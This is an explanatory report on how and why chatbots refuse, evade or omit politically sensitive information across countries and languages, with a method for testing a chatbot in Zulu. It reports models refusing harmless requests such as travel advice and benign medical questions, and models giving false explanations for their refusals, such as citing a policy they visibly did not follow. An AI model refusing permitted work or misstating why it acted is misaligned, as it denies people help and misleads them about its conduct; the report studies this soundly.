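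All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so weak language ability and the user's local law are unlikely to explain the differences. The researchers also switched off the optional content filters on the Google and Microsoft services that hosted the models, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. A finished chatbot with its filters on might refuse more often.

On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for criticism in the five permissive places and 34% in the five restrictive ones, but the rates differed widely between models. The table gives the rates that the Board reports for eight of them, each based on about 200 replies.

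| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Two Google models behaved quite differently, so a single company-wide rule is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals. The gap between the two groups of places was also specific to criticism. In both groups, models refused 41% of opinion requests and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

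#### Why a model's own explanation is unreliable

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. It refused all five about each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. A refusal to write one about Turkey's President Erdoğan cited a policy that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but the flyers about Trump and Charles show that the model followed no such policy.

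Gemini 3 Pro gave a similar reason for refusing some flyers about Xi, although it wrote every flyer about the leaders of the five permissive places. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their output are not reliable accounts of what caused it. A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing likely words, so it can describe a policy that doesn't exist. A student who asked the chatbot why it had refused the leaflet could easily get a false answer.

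#### What could explain the pattern

The Board could not determine the cause. It suspects that weaker differences come from associations in the training text and that more consistent ones come from post-training.

Some results fit learned caution better than a rule protecting certain governments. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protesting in restrictive places, but it also said that their governments should not be supported, usually citing human rights. These rationales may be no more reliable than the explanations for refusals, but a model trained to favour these governments would presumably have said they should be supported.

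Laws against criticism don't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and the effect was strongest in Anthropic's models. Perhaps the models had learned to be careful with anything related to China's claim to the island. Turkey does punish critics, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan.

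The companies could say whether they have rules about particular leaders. The Associated Press asked several of them about the study and received no immediate replies (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). The Board's report contains no replies from them.

None of the ten places was in Africa. The Board chose restrictive countries that are prominent in debates about online speech, so its figures are a poor guide to how models treat less-discussed governments. A model that is cautious because its training data contains a lot about arrests in Thailand might write a flyer about an equally repressive African government, while one that has learned to be careful about authoritarian governments in general might refuse. Repeating the two requests for criticism with ten African governments would take only 400 replies per model.

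### Less sensitive questions as a control

China has explicit rules about what generative AI services may produce. Since August 2023, its regulations have required these services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch.

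*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, tests whether models from China censor more by comparing four of them with five American models from 2023 and 2025. Pan and Xu asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

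BaiChuan refused 60% of the time when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The models from China also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Those differences could have arisen simply because the Chinese companies had less computing power, different training text or customers who wanted something else. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the questions, on subjects such as top leaders and regulations, which people in China can discuss within limits. They checked that information on each was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. If the models from China were weak or overcautious in general, they should have refused these questions about as often as the rest. They refused them much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank.

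The control is good evidence that technical weakness isn't the main cause. It's weaker evidence against censored training text, because Chinese websites also write about the subjects Baidu covers. Pan and Xu addressed this by asking the questions in English too. All the models refused less often in English, as one would expect if Chinese text played some part, but the change within each model was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. A shortage of text also seems more likely to produce a wrong answer than a refusal.

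Some answers were also wrong. One model from China described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a possible sign of censorship, but acknowledge that sparse knowledge can also produce them. This measure separated the Chinese and American models less clearly. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%.

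Pan and Xu still don't claim that regulation caused the refusals, because they observed existing models and could not compare the same model with and without the regulations. Their control shows that other factors can't explain the whole gap, though they may explain part of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the models from China, was the only one released before the 2023 regulations took effect. That fits a regulatory cause, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

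A political rule can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

### When criticism is missing from the training text

Governments can influence a model without contacting its developer. State media are usually free to read and easy to copy, while independent journalism may be paywalled or never published. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process in China.

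The researchers started with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for the same passages in CulturaX, a public collection of training text derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in the training data.

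To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. For example, the original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted articles answered no and described China as a "people's democracy".

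Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the effect therefore came from training on Chinese text in general. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so 6,400 articles may have changed it more than they would change a model already trained on plenty of it.

Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on the leading commercial models, but those models' answers show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that, in a blind comparison, people judged the Chinese answer to a question about China more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models asked in the national language also tended to describe the government more favourably where the press was less free. This could have other causes, because people who write in a country's language may think better of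 its government. The comparison also included only countries that were each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. That excludes French, so the result doesn't show how Senegalese state media might affect answers in French.

People in mainland China use simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in simplified characters, but not when prompted in traditional ones. A Western company is unlikely to have a rule that depends on the choice of characters, so censored text is a more plausible explanation.

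Tang reports that Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots this way. Missing text can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined why chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites and found little sign that Russia had manipulated the models. The references could arise where credible sources had published nothing on the subject. The same could happen in a language like Hausa or Wolof, where a single state broadcaster might supply much of the news text.

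Good sources can limit the damage. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They were less likely than search engines to repeat such stories uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But a chatbot can only correct a false story about a small country if someone has published a reliable account that it can learn from or find.

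### Refusing and leaving things out

A model can also answer a political question but leave out important information. Noels and colleagues measured both refusal and selective omission by asking 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages per model (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Of the 156,486 replies they analysed, 3.3% were refusals.

The study separated error messages and stock replies, which suggest a filter outside the model, from refusals in varied wording, which suggest the model's own training. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave stock replies, and they refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. This looks like a rule for a domestic audience. Only DeepSeek and Gemini produced error messages, and Gemini did so far more often with its default safety filters on. With those filters,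 Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so sensitivity about domestic politics isn't limited to authoritarian states.

Replies with varied wording are harder to interpret. Noels and colleagues point out that some of them were only statements that the model had no information about the person. Such a reply could result from excessive caution or from a real lack of information. For a little-known minister in Malawi, the obvious explanation would be a gap in the training text.

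Omissions are even harder to measure, because there is no agreed list of what a good description should include. Noels and colleagues counted a model as omitting a detail, such as a particular crime a politician had committed, if it left the detail out but at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned it. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese politicians but often omitted details by this measure, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the omissions.

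However, Wenxiaoyan also gave short answers, which leave more out on any subject. Enough models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so the results for China are uncertain. Most of the models were Western, which may make the others appear to omit more than they do. The method also can't detect a fact that censorship has removed from every model's training text, because no model would mention it.

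#### Chatbots on Russia

A restriction can also apply in one language and not another. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, about politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search could find the answer. Bard itself may not have had that information, but a consistent refusal looks more like a rule than a lack of knowledge.

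The source of the rule is less clear. Bard's refusals broadly matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to data leaked from the Russian company Yandex. That doesn't prove Google was following them, because a company trying to avoid false statements about a war and its leaders would restrict many of the same subjects. A later test found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

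The chatbots also made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Newer versions of ChatGPT made fewer, but the difference between languages remained. Bard was more likely than the others to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny. The same chatbot, asked in Russian, could therefore refuse a question about Putin and make a false claim about one of his critics.

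#### Taking the politics out of a question

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate safety refusals from political ones by rewording the questions. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive requests, such as how to undermine China's position on Taiwan in international forums. They then reduced each request to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. The reworded question has no harmful aim, so they count a refusal of it as censorship. They summarise the change as follows:

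S = 1 − Rc / Rr

Rr is the share of original requests that a model refuses, and Rc is the share it refuses after the rewording. If a model refuses 40% of the originals and 10% of the reworded versions, S is 0.75, meaning refusals fell by three-quarters.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the seven models they tested censor to some extent. But they interpret their results inconsistently, treating a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship in one place and the refusals that remain as censorship in another. The rewording also makes the task much easier, because a model can comply by answering "yes" without giving any information. A high S could mean that the model refused because of the harmful aim, or that it would name a subject but not discuss it.

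### Whether evasive replies in Zulu are moderation

All these distinctions are harder to make when a model is also weak in the language. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested 15 models in 13 languages, including Arabic, Afrikaans and Zulu. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sex, hate and other dangerous subjects, and sent translations of a selection to each model. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries, including Egypt and South Africa, and collected more than 700,000 replies.

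Lipphardt and colleagues called outright refusals "hard moderation" and evasive replies "soft moderation". The share of evasive replies was 14.3% in German and 24.9% in Zulu. They suggest that the models were trained on too little Zulu and defaulted to safe replies. They also raise the possibility of intentional bias, but they did not test either explanation.

Comparing only evasive replies in Zulu and German is misleading, because the study counted a reply that was both a refusal and evasive only as a refusal, and German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3%. Adding the two categories gives 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu, which narrows the gap from 10.6 points to 6.2. The totals also imply that models refused outright only about 9% of the time in Zulu. If strict rules were the main reason for the Zulu result, one would expect more refusals.

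#### What counted as evasive

The label covered ten types of reply. Some are plausible signs of a guardrail, such as citing a policy or adding a long disclaimer. Others might occur because the model had not understood the question: asking for clarification, answering something else or giving false information. A model with weak Zulu would give these replies more often, and the study would record them as moderation.

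Two general-purpose models and a specially trained classifier labelled the replies. Across all the languages, the general-purpose models labelled about 16% and 17% of replies as evasive, while the classifier labelled 54%. Two people checked more than 12,000 labels and found the classifier right 91% of the time, but its definition of evasion was broad. For example, it flagged a reply that openly disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people, though many readers would consider that reply a direct answer.

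Lipphardt and colleagues generated most of the classifier's training examples by having an older version of ChatGPT reply to 102 offensive or dangerous prompts and 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise unpleasant subjects as well as evasive answers. The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for Zulu.

As a check, the study included a version of an older model, WizardLM, without guardrails. The classifier still flagged 13% of its replies, and the two general-purpose models flagged 20% and 42%. Lipphardt and colleagues explain that the general-purpose models flagged replies in which WizardLM agreed with hateful statements. Whatever the reason, if this many replies from an unrestricted model are labeled as moderated, the labels can't show that a 10.6-point difference between languages comes from guardrails.

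The Zulu figure is also weak evidence about how the models treat political prompts. It covers every subject, and across all languages the models moderated 17% of political prompts but 70% of those in the general "unsafe" category. Only five of the political statements were specifically about South Africa. Most of the political prompts in Zulu were translations of statements about other countries, such as Cuba or Iran.

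#### Location and online service

In the study's results by country, the connection in Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, which left only DeepSeek, Grok and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of any model in the study, so the different mix of models could explain the higher rate without any rule about Russia.

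Comparing the same model in different places is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when used from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The user's location apparently mattered, but it's hard to think of a rule that would protect German politicians most strictly in India.

DeepSeek's model is free to download, so Lipphardt and colleagues could also compare a copy on their own computers with the company's online service. On statements about religion in China, the online service moderated 41% of the time and the local copy about 24%. This difference suggests that the online service adds a restriction. But GPT-4o mini moderated the same statements only 1.7% of the time, so much of DeepSeek's moderation seems to come from the model itself. Post-training or censored text in the training data could have caused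 it.

The researchers have published the replies, so Zulu speakers could sort a sample of the evasive Zulu ones by hand. If most were irrelevant or confused, weak Zulu would be the better explanation. If most were fluent and changed the subject only when the question was sensitive, the evidence for moderation would be much stronger.

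## Finding the cause by testing a chatbot from outside

The Zulu moderation figure was hard to interpret because it counted evasive replies together with replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. Someone with only a chat window can avoid this problem by labelling replies more carefully and by using matched prompts, which are two versions of the same request that differ in only one respect.

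Suppose a health charity in Durban notices that a chatbot often fails to answer its clients' questions in Zulu. Some questions are about medicines, a subject companies often restrict. Others are about ordinary things, such as cooking beans or registering a child for school. The charity wants to know whether the chatbot's Zulu is weak or a safety rule is blocking the answers, because it would ask the company for something different in each case.

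### Four labels for replies

A fluent Zulu speaker reads each reply and gives it one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | The reply is relevant, understandable and reasonably complete | Clear instructions for storing a child's fever medicine |
| Genuine refusal | The reply declines on the grounds that the request is harmful or forbidden | "I can't advise on medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." |
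| Language deflection | The reply declines by citing difficulty with the language | "My Zulu is limited. Could you ask in English?" |
| Unusable answer | The reply is garbled, generic or off-topic | The question repeated back, or general advice to stay healthy |

The last three are *non-answers*. A notice from a safety filter counts as a refusal. If the connection is lost, the tester should ask again, because there was no reply to classify. A fluent answer with a wrong fact is still an answer, but the tester should note it separately because it suggests missing knowledge more than a restriction.

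*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes some harder cases. Government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, and had people label the replies. When asked in Swahili what to do about a hacked online tax account, a model gave instructions for viewing the account's transactions. The answer was fluent and harmless but unusable. Another Swahili reply contained a refusal to reveal a secret word, followed by the word itself. The label should depend on what the user received, so that reply does not count as a refusal.

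Refusals can also be hard to recognise. Vij and colleagues found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A reply that politely refers the user to a pharmacist without giving the dose is still a refusal. The institutes at first asked only whether a reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. They had to add a "not applicable" label partway through, and recommend more labels for garbled, off-topic and mixed-language replies.

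Labeling refusals, deflections and unusable replies separately can change the conclusion of a test. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited Chinese and Hindi replies from four small models and found that only 40.0% of the supposedly safe replies were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were deflections or unusable. The table gives the results for each language and adds Swahili, Igbo and four commercial models.

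| Required language | Small models, refusals | Small models, deflections or unusable | Commercial models, refusals | Commercial models, deflections or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.5% | 36.8% | 76.6% | 17.5% |
| Hindi | 30.5% | 64.7% | 77.9% | 14.8% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | 71.6% | 90.9% | 6.1% |
| Igbo | 8.9% | 88.9% | 81.3% | 14.2% |

The remaining replies were at least partly harmful. In Igbo, fewer than one in ten of the small models' supposedly safe replies were refusals. Most were failures to answer, so a test that counted only harmful replies would have wrongly credited the models' guardrails. For the commercial models, attributing the safe replies to guardrails would have been roughly right.

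These percentages are approximate because software assigned the labels and nobody checked them by hand. If bland replies, which may be deliberate, don't count as failures, the small models' share of deflections and unusable answers in Igbo and Swahili together falls from 79.2% to 62.5%, still a clear majority. Azime and colleagues make the same distinction in AFRIGUARD's scoring rules, which give a low safety score to an answer that is harmless only because it is incoherent or off-topic.

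### Why a person should do the labelling

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. This is risky when the judge is also weak in the language.

Automatic judges seem to have particular difficulty recognising refusals. In the Japanese part of the joint test, people found 152 refusals among 400 replies from one model, and the automatic judge recognised only 67 of them. For the other model, it recognised 150 out of 224. Plenty of Japanese text exists, so the judge may have missed refusals partly because they were worded indirectly. The judge also recorded "no refusal" for a Swahili reply that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), although Swahili was not among the six languages where the judge and the human labellers disagreed most.

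A judge can also mistake an ordinary reply for a refusal. In a study of political figures by Noels and colleagues, the judge made this error on a Gemini reply that only explained that there are two famous people called Michael Collins.

Many researchers don't check for such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automatic judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. Eight of them never compared the judge with human judgments or reference answers, and three of those eight used it on text in low-resource languages. Another paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human judgments only in English. The only sub-Saharan languages in any of the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá, so a tester has little evidence about which judge to trust in Zulu.

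A larger judge model may not solve the problem. The review cites an experiment in which judges' verdicts in 25 languages had an average consistency of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

The errors also go in both directions. An older study cited in the review found that GPT-4 tended to give scores that were too high, especially in lower-resource languages. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language teaching in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers, and the two disagreed more in Yorùbá and Zulu than in languages such as Amharic. A tester therefore can't correct a judge's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The judge's instructions matter too, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes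 that researchers need to validate both the judge and the prompting method in each language.

If there are too many replies to read, an automatic judge can sort them first. A fluent speaker should then check a random sample from every label in every language, including replies the judge called good. Ideally, the speaker shouldn't see the judge's labels. The labellers in the joint test could see them, and the Japanese team suggested hiding them in future.

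People make mistakes too, and some of the Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. The charity could have two speakers label the same 50 replies separately, discuss their disagreements, and agree on a rule before labeling the rest.

### Changing one thing at a time

The charity should next choose its questions so that each comparison changes only one thing. It should ask each question in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, because earlier messages can affect a reply.

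#### The language

The first test is to ask the chatbot the same question in English and in Zulu. A bad translation can spoil the comparison, because a model that seems to answer the wrong question may be correctly answering a mistranslated one. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations were inadequate. For example, English names left in a translated question produced a mixture of languages, and machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy editing.

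It is safer to have a fluent speaker write each question as a client would ask it. A second speaker who hasn't seen the English version can then explain what the Zulu question means. If the explanation doesn't match the English, the question needs rewriting.

Testing a third language helps to check whether the company has simply limited the chatbot to English. If the chatbot answers well in French but not in Zulu, it has no such limit. If it fails in both, the company is more likely to have restricted it to a fixed list of languages.

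#### The country

The tester can also keep the language the same, change the country and see how the replies go wrong. If a chatbot gives the right vaccination rate for Britain and the wrong one for Malawi, it probably lacks facts about Malawi. If it refuses a question about one government and answers the same question about another, the cause could be a rule about that country, caution learned in training, or censored training text.

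In an example from Yadav and colleagues, Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France. A difference between only two countries has many possible causes. Testing five or six countries would make the pattern easier to interpret, especially if one had little text online but a tolerant government, and another had a lot of text online and a strict government.

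#### The sensitivity of the topic

Some questions should be on subjects that a company might restrict, and others on neutral ones. Pan and Xu's 145-question comparison included less sensitive questions for the same reason. The two groups should otherwise be about equally difficult. If all the medical questions contain technical terms and all the neutral ones are about cooking, a model with weak Zulu will do worse on the medical questions even without a guardrail. Questions about bicycle repair or tax forms would be a fairer match because they also need specialised words.

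#### The required answer language

The charity can ask a question in Zulu and request an answer in English, then do the reverse. If the English answer to the Zulu question is good, the chatbot understood the question and has trouble writing Zulu. If it answers in good Zulu when asked in English but fails when asked in Zulu, it probably has trouble understanding the question.

The tester should state the answer language every time in this comparison, because models often default to one otherwise. In the joint test, one model answered 62% of a set of Japanese prompts in English.

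A refusal that disappears when the answer is in English instead of Zulu is harder to explain. The model might refuse because it lacks the words to answer carefully in Zulu, or a filter that checks answers might be misclassifying Zulu text. An error code or a stock sentence in place of an answer would suggest the filter.

#### The interface and the account's location

Many companies sell access to the model behind their chat app through an API, an interface for software developers that often has fewer standing instructions and filters. If the app refuses a question that the API answers, the restriction is probably in the app. The tester needs to check that both use the same version of the model, because free apps sometimes run a smaller one.

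To test for a rule that depends on location, the charity could have colleagues in Kenya and Britain ask the chatbot the same questions from their own accounts on the same day. They should use the same subscription and language settings. A small difference may still be due to chance, so they should repeat the questions before blaming a rule.

### Repeating questions and keeping a record

Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so one reply is weak evidence. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 prompts from standard safety tests and repeated each one 20 times at various settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different verdicts on different tries, such as a refusal once and a partial answer another time.

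The number of repeats needed depends mainly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the replies are. For one Llama model, a single reply matched the most common verdict 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest tested. Three replies gave more than 97% accuracy at a low temperature, but only about 95% at higher ones. Some of the variation came from the automatic judge, which sometimes labeled similar replies differently.

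Chat apps rarely let users see or change the temperature. Five tries per question is a reasonable minimum, with ten for any question that gets mixed results. Larsen found that borderline requests got the least consistent results. Nearly nine in ten prompts about copyrighted text got inconsistent verdicts by the study's definition, while none of the prompts about self-harm did. The charity should therefore expect more variation on questions about everyday medicines than on obviously dangerous ones.

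For each try, the charity should save the exact question, the full reply, the date and time, the product and model name, the account's location, and any error code or notice. API users can record more. According to Google Cloud's developer reference page *GenerateContentResponse*, each response includes the model version, the time of the request and an ID, and reports the filter's results for the prompt separately. Google's API also has different codes for replies stopped by a safety filter, a length limit or an unsupported language. A user of the chat app might see the same half-finished sentence in all three cases.

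Sorting the saved replies alphabetically makes stock replies easy to spot. Noels and colleagues identified them by counting how often the identical refusal appeared for different questions. DeepSeek's answer about Liu Xiaobo was a general apology that described the chatbot as "helpful and harmless" and contained nothing about him. If the same apology appears after a question about headache tablets, it probably comes from a filter or a very rigid response learned in post-training.

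#### Models that change during the test

A company can also change a model without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months and recorded each model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, but a sudden, lasting shift suggests something has changed.

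They found 37 suspected changes at seven companies. None were at OpenAI, and 34 involved open models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the companies they contacted said they could not share details, and one of these added that it made changes regularly. The method can't tell a new version of a model from a change in the hardware or software that runs it, so some of the 37 may have had little effect on the answers.

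The average was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, a week-long test would have about a 2% chance of overlapping with a change. Asking the English questions in March and the Zulu ones in September would make that chance much higher, and any difference in the answers might have nothing to do with language. Chat apps may change more often, because the company can also rewrite the standing instructions. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached people using Grok on the social network X.

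The simplest protection is to ask the English and Zulu questions in a random order over a few days, so that an update would affect both languages about equally. The charity could also put the same 20 questions to the chatbot on the first and last day, and start again if the results clearly differ.

### A worked example

Suppose the charity has asked all its questions and counted the non-answers. The numbers here are invented.

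| | Sensitive questions | Neutral questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Zulu | 35% | 18% | 17 points |

The extra failures in Zulu point to a coverage gap. The chatbot fails to answer 18% of the neutral Zulu questions, where no guardrail should apply, and sensitivity adds almost the same number of non-answers in both languages. The sensitive questions alone, with 35% unanswered in Zulu and 20% in English, could wrongly suggest that the company censors Zulu more heavily. The chatbot does seem to have a guardrail on sensitive subjects, but it affects Zulu and English speakers about equally.

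If the failure rate on neutral Zulu questions were 3% instead of 18%, the gap between sensitive and neutral questions in Zulu would be 32 points. The chatbot would handle ordinary Zulu almost as well as ordinary English, so weak Zulu could no longer explain most of the failures on sensitive questions. That would suggest a guardrail that is stricter in Zulu, either by design or by mistake.

#### When the neutral figure is high

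Subtraction becomes misleading when a chatbot fails on a large share of neutral questions, because a guardrail can't remove an answer that was already unusable. A better method is to estimate how many sensitive questions would fail in Zulu if the guardrail worked exactly as it does in English:

expected = 1 − (1 − Nz) × (1 − Se) / (1 − Ne)

Nz is the share of neutral questions in Zulu that get no answer. Se and Ne are the shares for sensitive and neutral questions in English. In the first example, the chatbot answers 98% of neutral questions and 80% of sensitive ones in English, so the guardrail lets through about 82% of the answers. In Zulu, the chatbot answers 82% of neutral questions. If the guardrail also let through about 82% of those answers, the chatbot would answer 67% of sensitive questions and leave 33% unanswered, which is very close to the observed 35%.

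With a neutral Zulu figure of 3%, the expected share would be 21%, far below 35%. If the neutral figure were 60%, the same guardrail would produce 67% on sensitive questions, a gap of only 7 points. Someone who subtracted one figure from the other might wrongly conclude that the guardrail was weaker in Zulu.

The formula assumes that language problems and guardrails affect answers independently. This won't be quite true if, for example, the chatbot is more likely to refuse a question it only half understands.

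#### Checking the types of non-answer

A filter that reacts badly to Zulu itself would block neutral and sensitive questions alike, so the totals could look just like those from a coverage gap. The labels help to tell the two apart. If the 18% non-answer rate on neutral questions consisted of 14 points of unusable answers, 3 of deflections and 1 of refusals, the model's weak Zulu would be the obvious explanation. If 15 of the 18 points were refusals or filter notices, the charity should suspect a filter, because there is no good reason to refuse harmless questions such as how to cook beans.

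#### How many questions to ask

With 100 different questions in each of the four groups, the difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In the first example the difference is 1 point, so the true difference could still be 14 points, as in the second example. With 400 questions per group, the margin falls to about 7 points. Using the same questions in both languages usually makes the margin somewhat smaller.

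Repeating each question makes its result more reliable, but it can't make up for having too few questions. A hundred questions per group, with five tries each, gives 2,000 replies, which would take about 17 hours to label at half a minute each. This test would be enough to establish that the chatbot fails more often on neutral questions in Zulu than in English, since the difference of 16 points is twice its margin of error. The charity would need a larger test to rule out a moderately stricter guardrail.

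### Telling a deliberate rule from a misfire

If the larger gap appeared, the charity still would not know whether the company had intended it. The company might have set a stricter rule for Zulu because it hadn't checked its medical answers in that language, or a filter trained on very little Zulu might be flagging harmless questions as dangerous.

A further test is to compare pairs of sensitive questions that share most of their words but where the likely rule covers only one. For example, one question might ask how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old, and the other where to keep paracetamol so that a three-year-old can't reach it. A rule against giving doses should block the first and allow the second. The charity could write 50 such pairs and put them to the chatbot in both languages. Mildly restricted questions are enough, so it doesn't need to write anything dangerous.

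Suppose that in Zulu the chatbot refuses 45 of the dose questions and two of the storage questions. It distinguishes the two kinds well, so a deliberate rule is the better explanation. If it refuses 30 dose questions and 25 storage questions in Zulu, but only one storage question in English, the guardrail is probably misfiring, because it blocks half the harmless questions and lets through 20 that the rule was apparently meant to stop.

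Another check is to reword the questions. A deliberate rule should apply however a request is phrased, but a filter that reacts to particular words will stop blocking the request when those words are removed. Words with several meanings are especially useful for this test. For example, a Yorùbá filter that treats *ogun* as "war" might block a question about the god of iron, but it should allow the question if the writer identifies the god in some other way.

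*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used harmless prompts of this kind, each closely matched to a harmful one, to measure false refusals in many languages. In Amharic, a Llama model refused 25.0% of the harmless prompts on safety grounds, and a version of Apertus refused 14.3%. After additional multilingual safety training, both figures fell to zero. In Basque, which the additional training did not include, Llama's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.9%. Better training could remove most of these refusals, which suggests they were errors rather than a policy the developers wanted.

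A low rate of false refusals can also be a sign that a model handles the language poorly. A version of Olmo, another open model, refused only 6.5% of the harmless prompts in Amharic but 44.8% in Arabic and 47.9% in Czech, possibly because it processed Amharic too poorly to detect anything suspicious. The tester should therefore check that the other replies were good answers.

A very broad rule can also look like a misfiring filter. If the company had banned all discussion of medicines in Zulu, nearly all the storage questions should fail too, however they were worded, whereas a misfiring filter tends to block only some of them. The company's published policies may mention such a ban, and the charity can also ask the company, using the chatbot replies it saved as evidence.

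Asking the chatbot to explain itself is much less useful, because its explanation can be false. Claude replied that it had a policy against flyers about any political figure, but it had written some about Donald Trump. When Noels and colleagues gave Mistral a misspelt version of the name Clara Petacci, it replied that it relied on data from before 2023. Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, died in 1945, so the misspelling is a far more likely reason for the failure.

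A chatbot's explanation can still suggest what to test next. If the chatbot says it never discusses medicines, the charity can ask it about medicines in English. If it says it can't write Zulu, the charity can ask it for a recipe in Zulu.

### Symptoms, likely causes and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or off-topic replies in Zulu, even to neutral questions | Coverage gap in the language | Ask the same neutral questions in English |
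| Poor answers in Zulu, but good English answers to the same Zulu questions | The model understands Zulu but can't write it well | Ask in English and require an answer in Zulu |
| Fluent answers in any language with wrong local facts | Coverage gap about the place | Keep the language the same and name a better-documented country |
| A reply that cites difficulty with Zulu | Weak Zulu, or a fixed list of supported languages | Ask for a simple Zulu text, then try the same model through its API |
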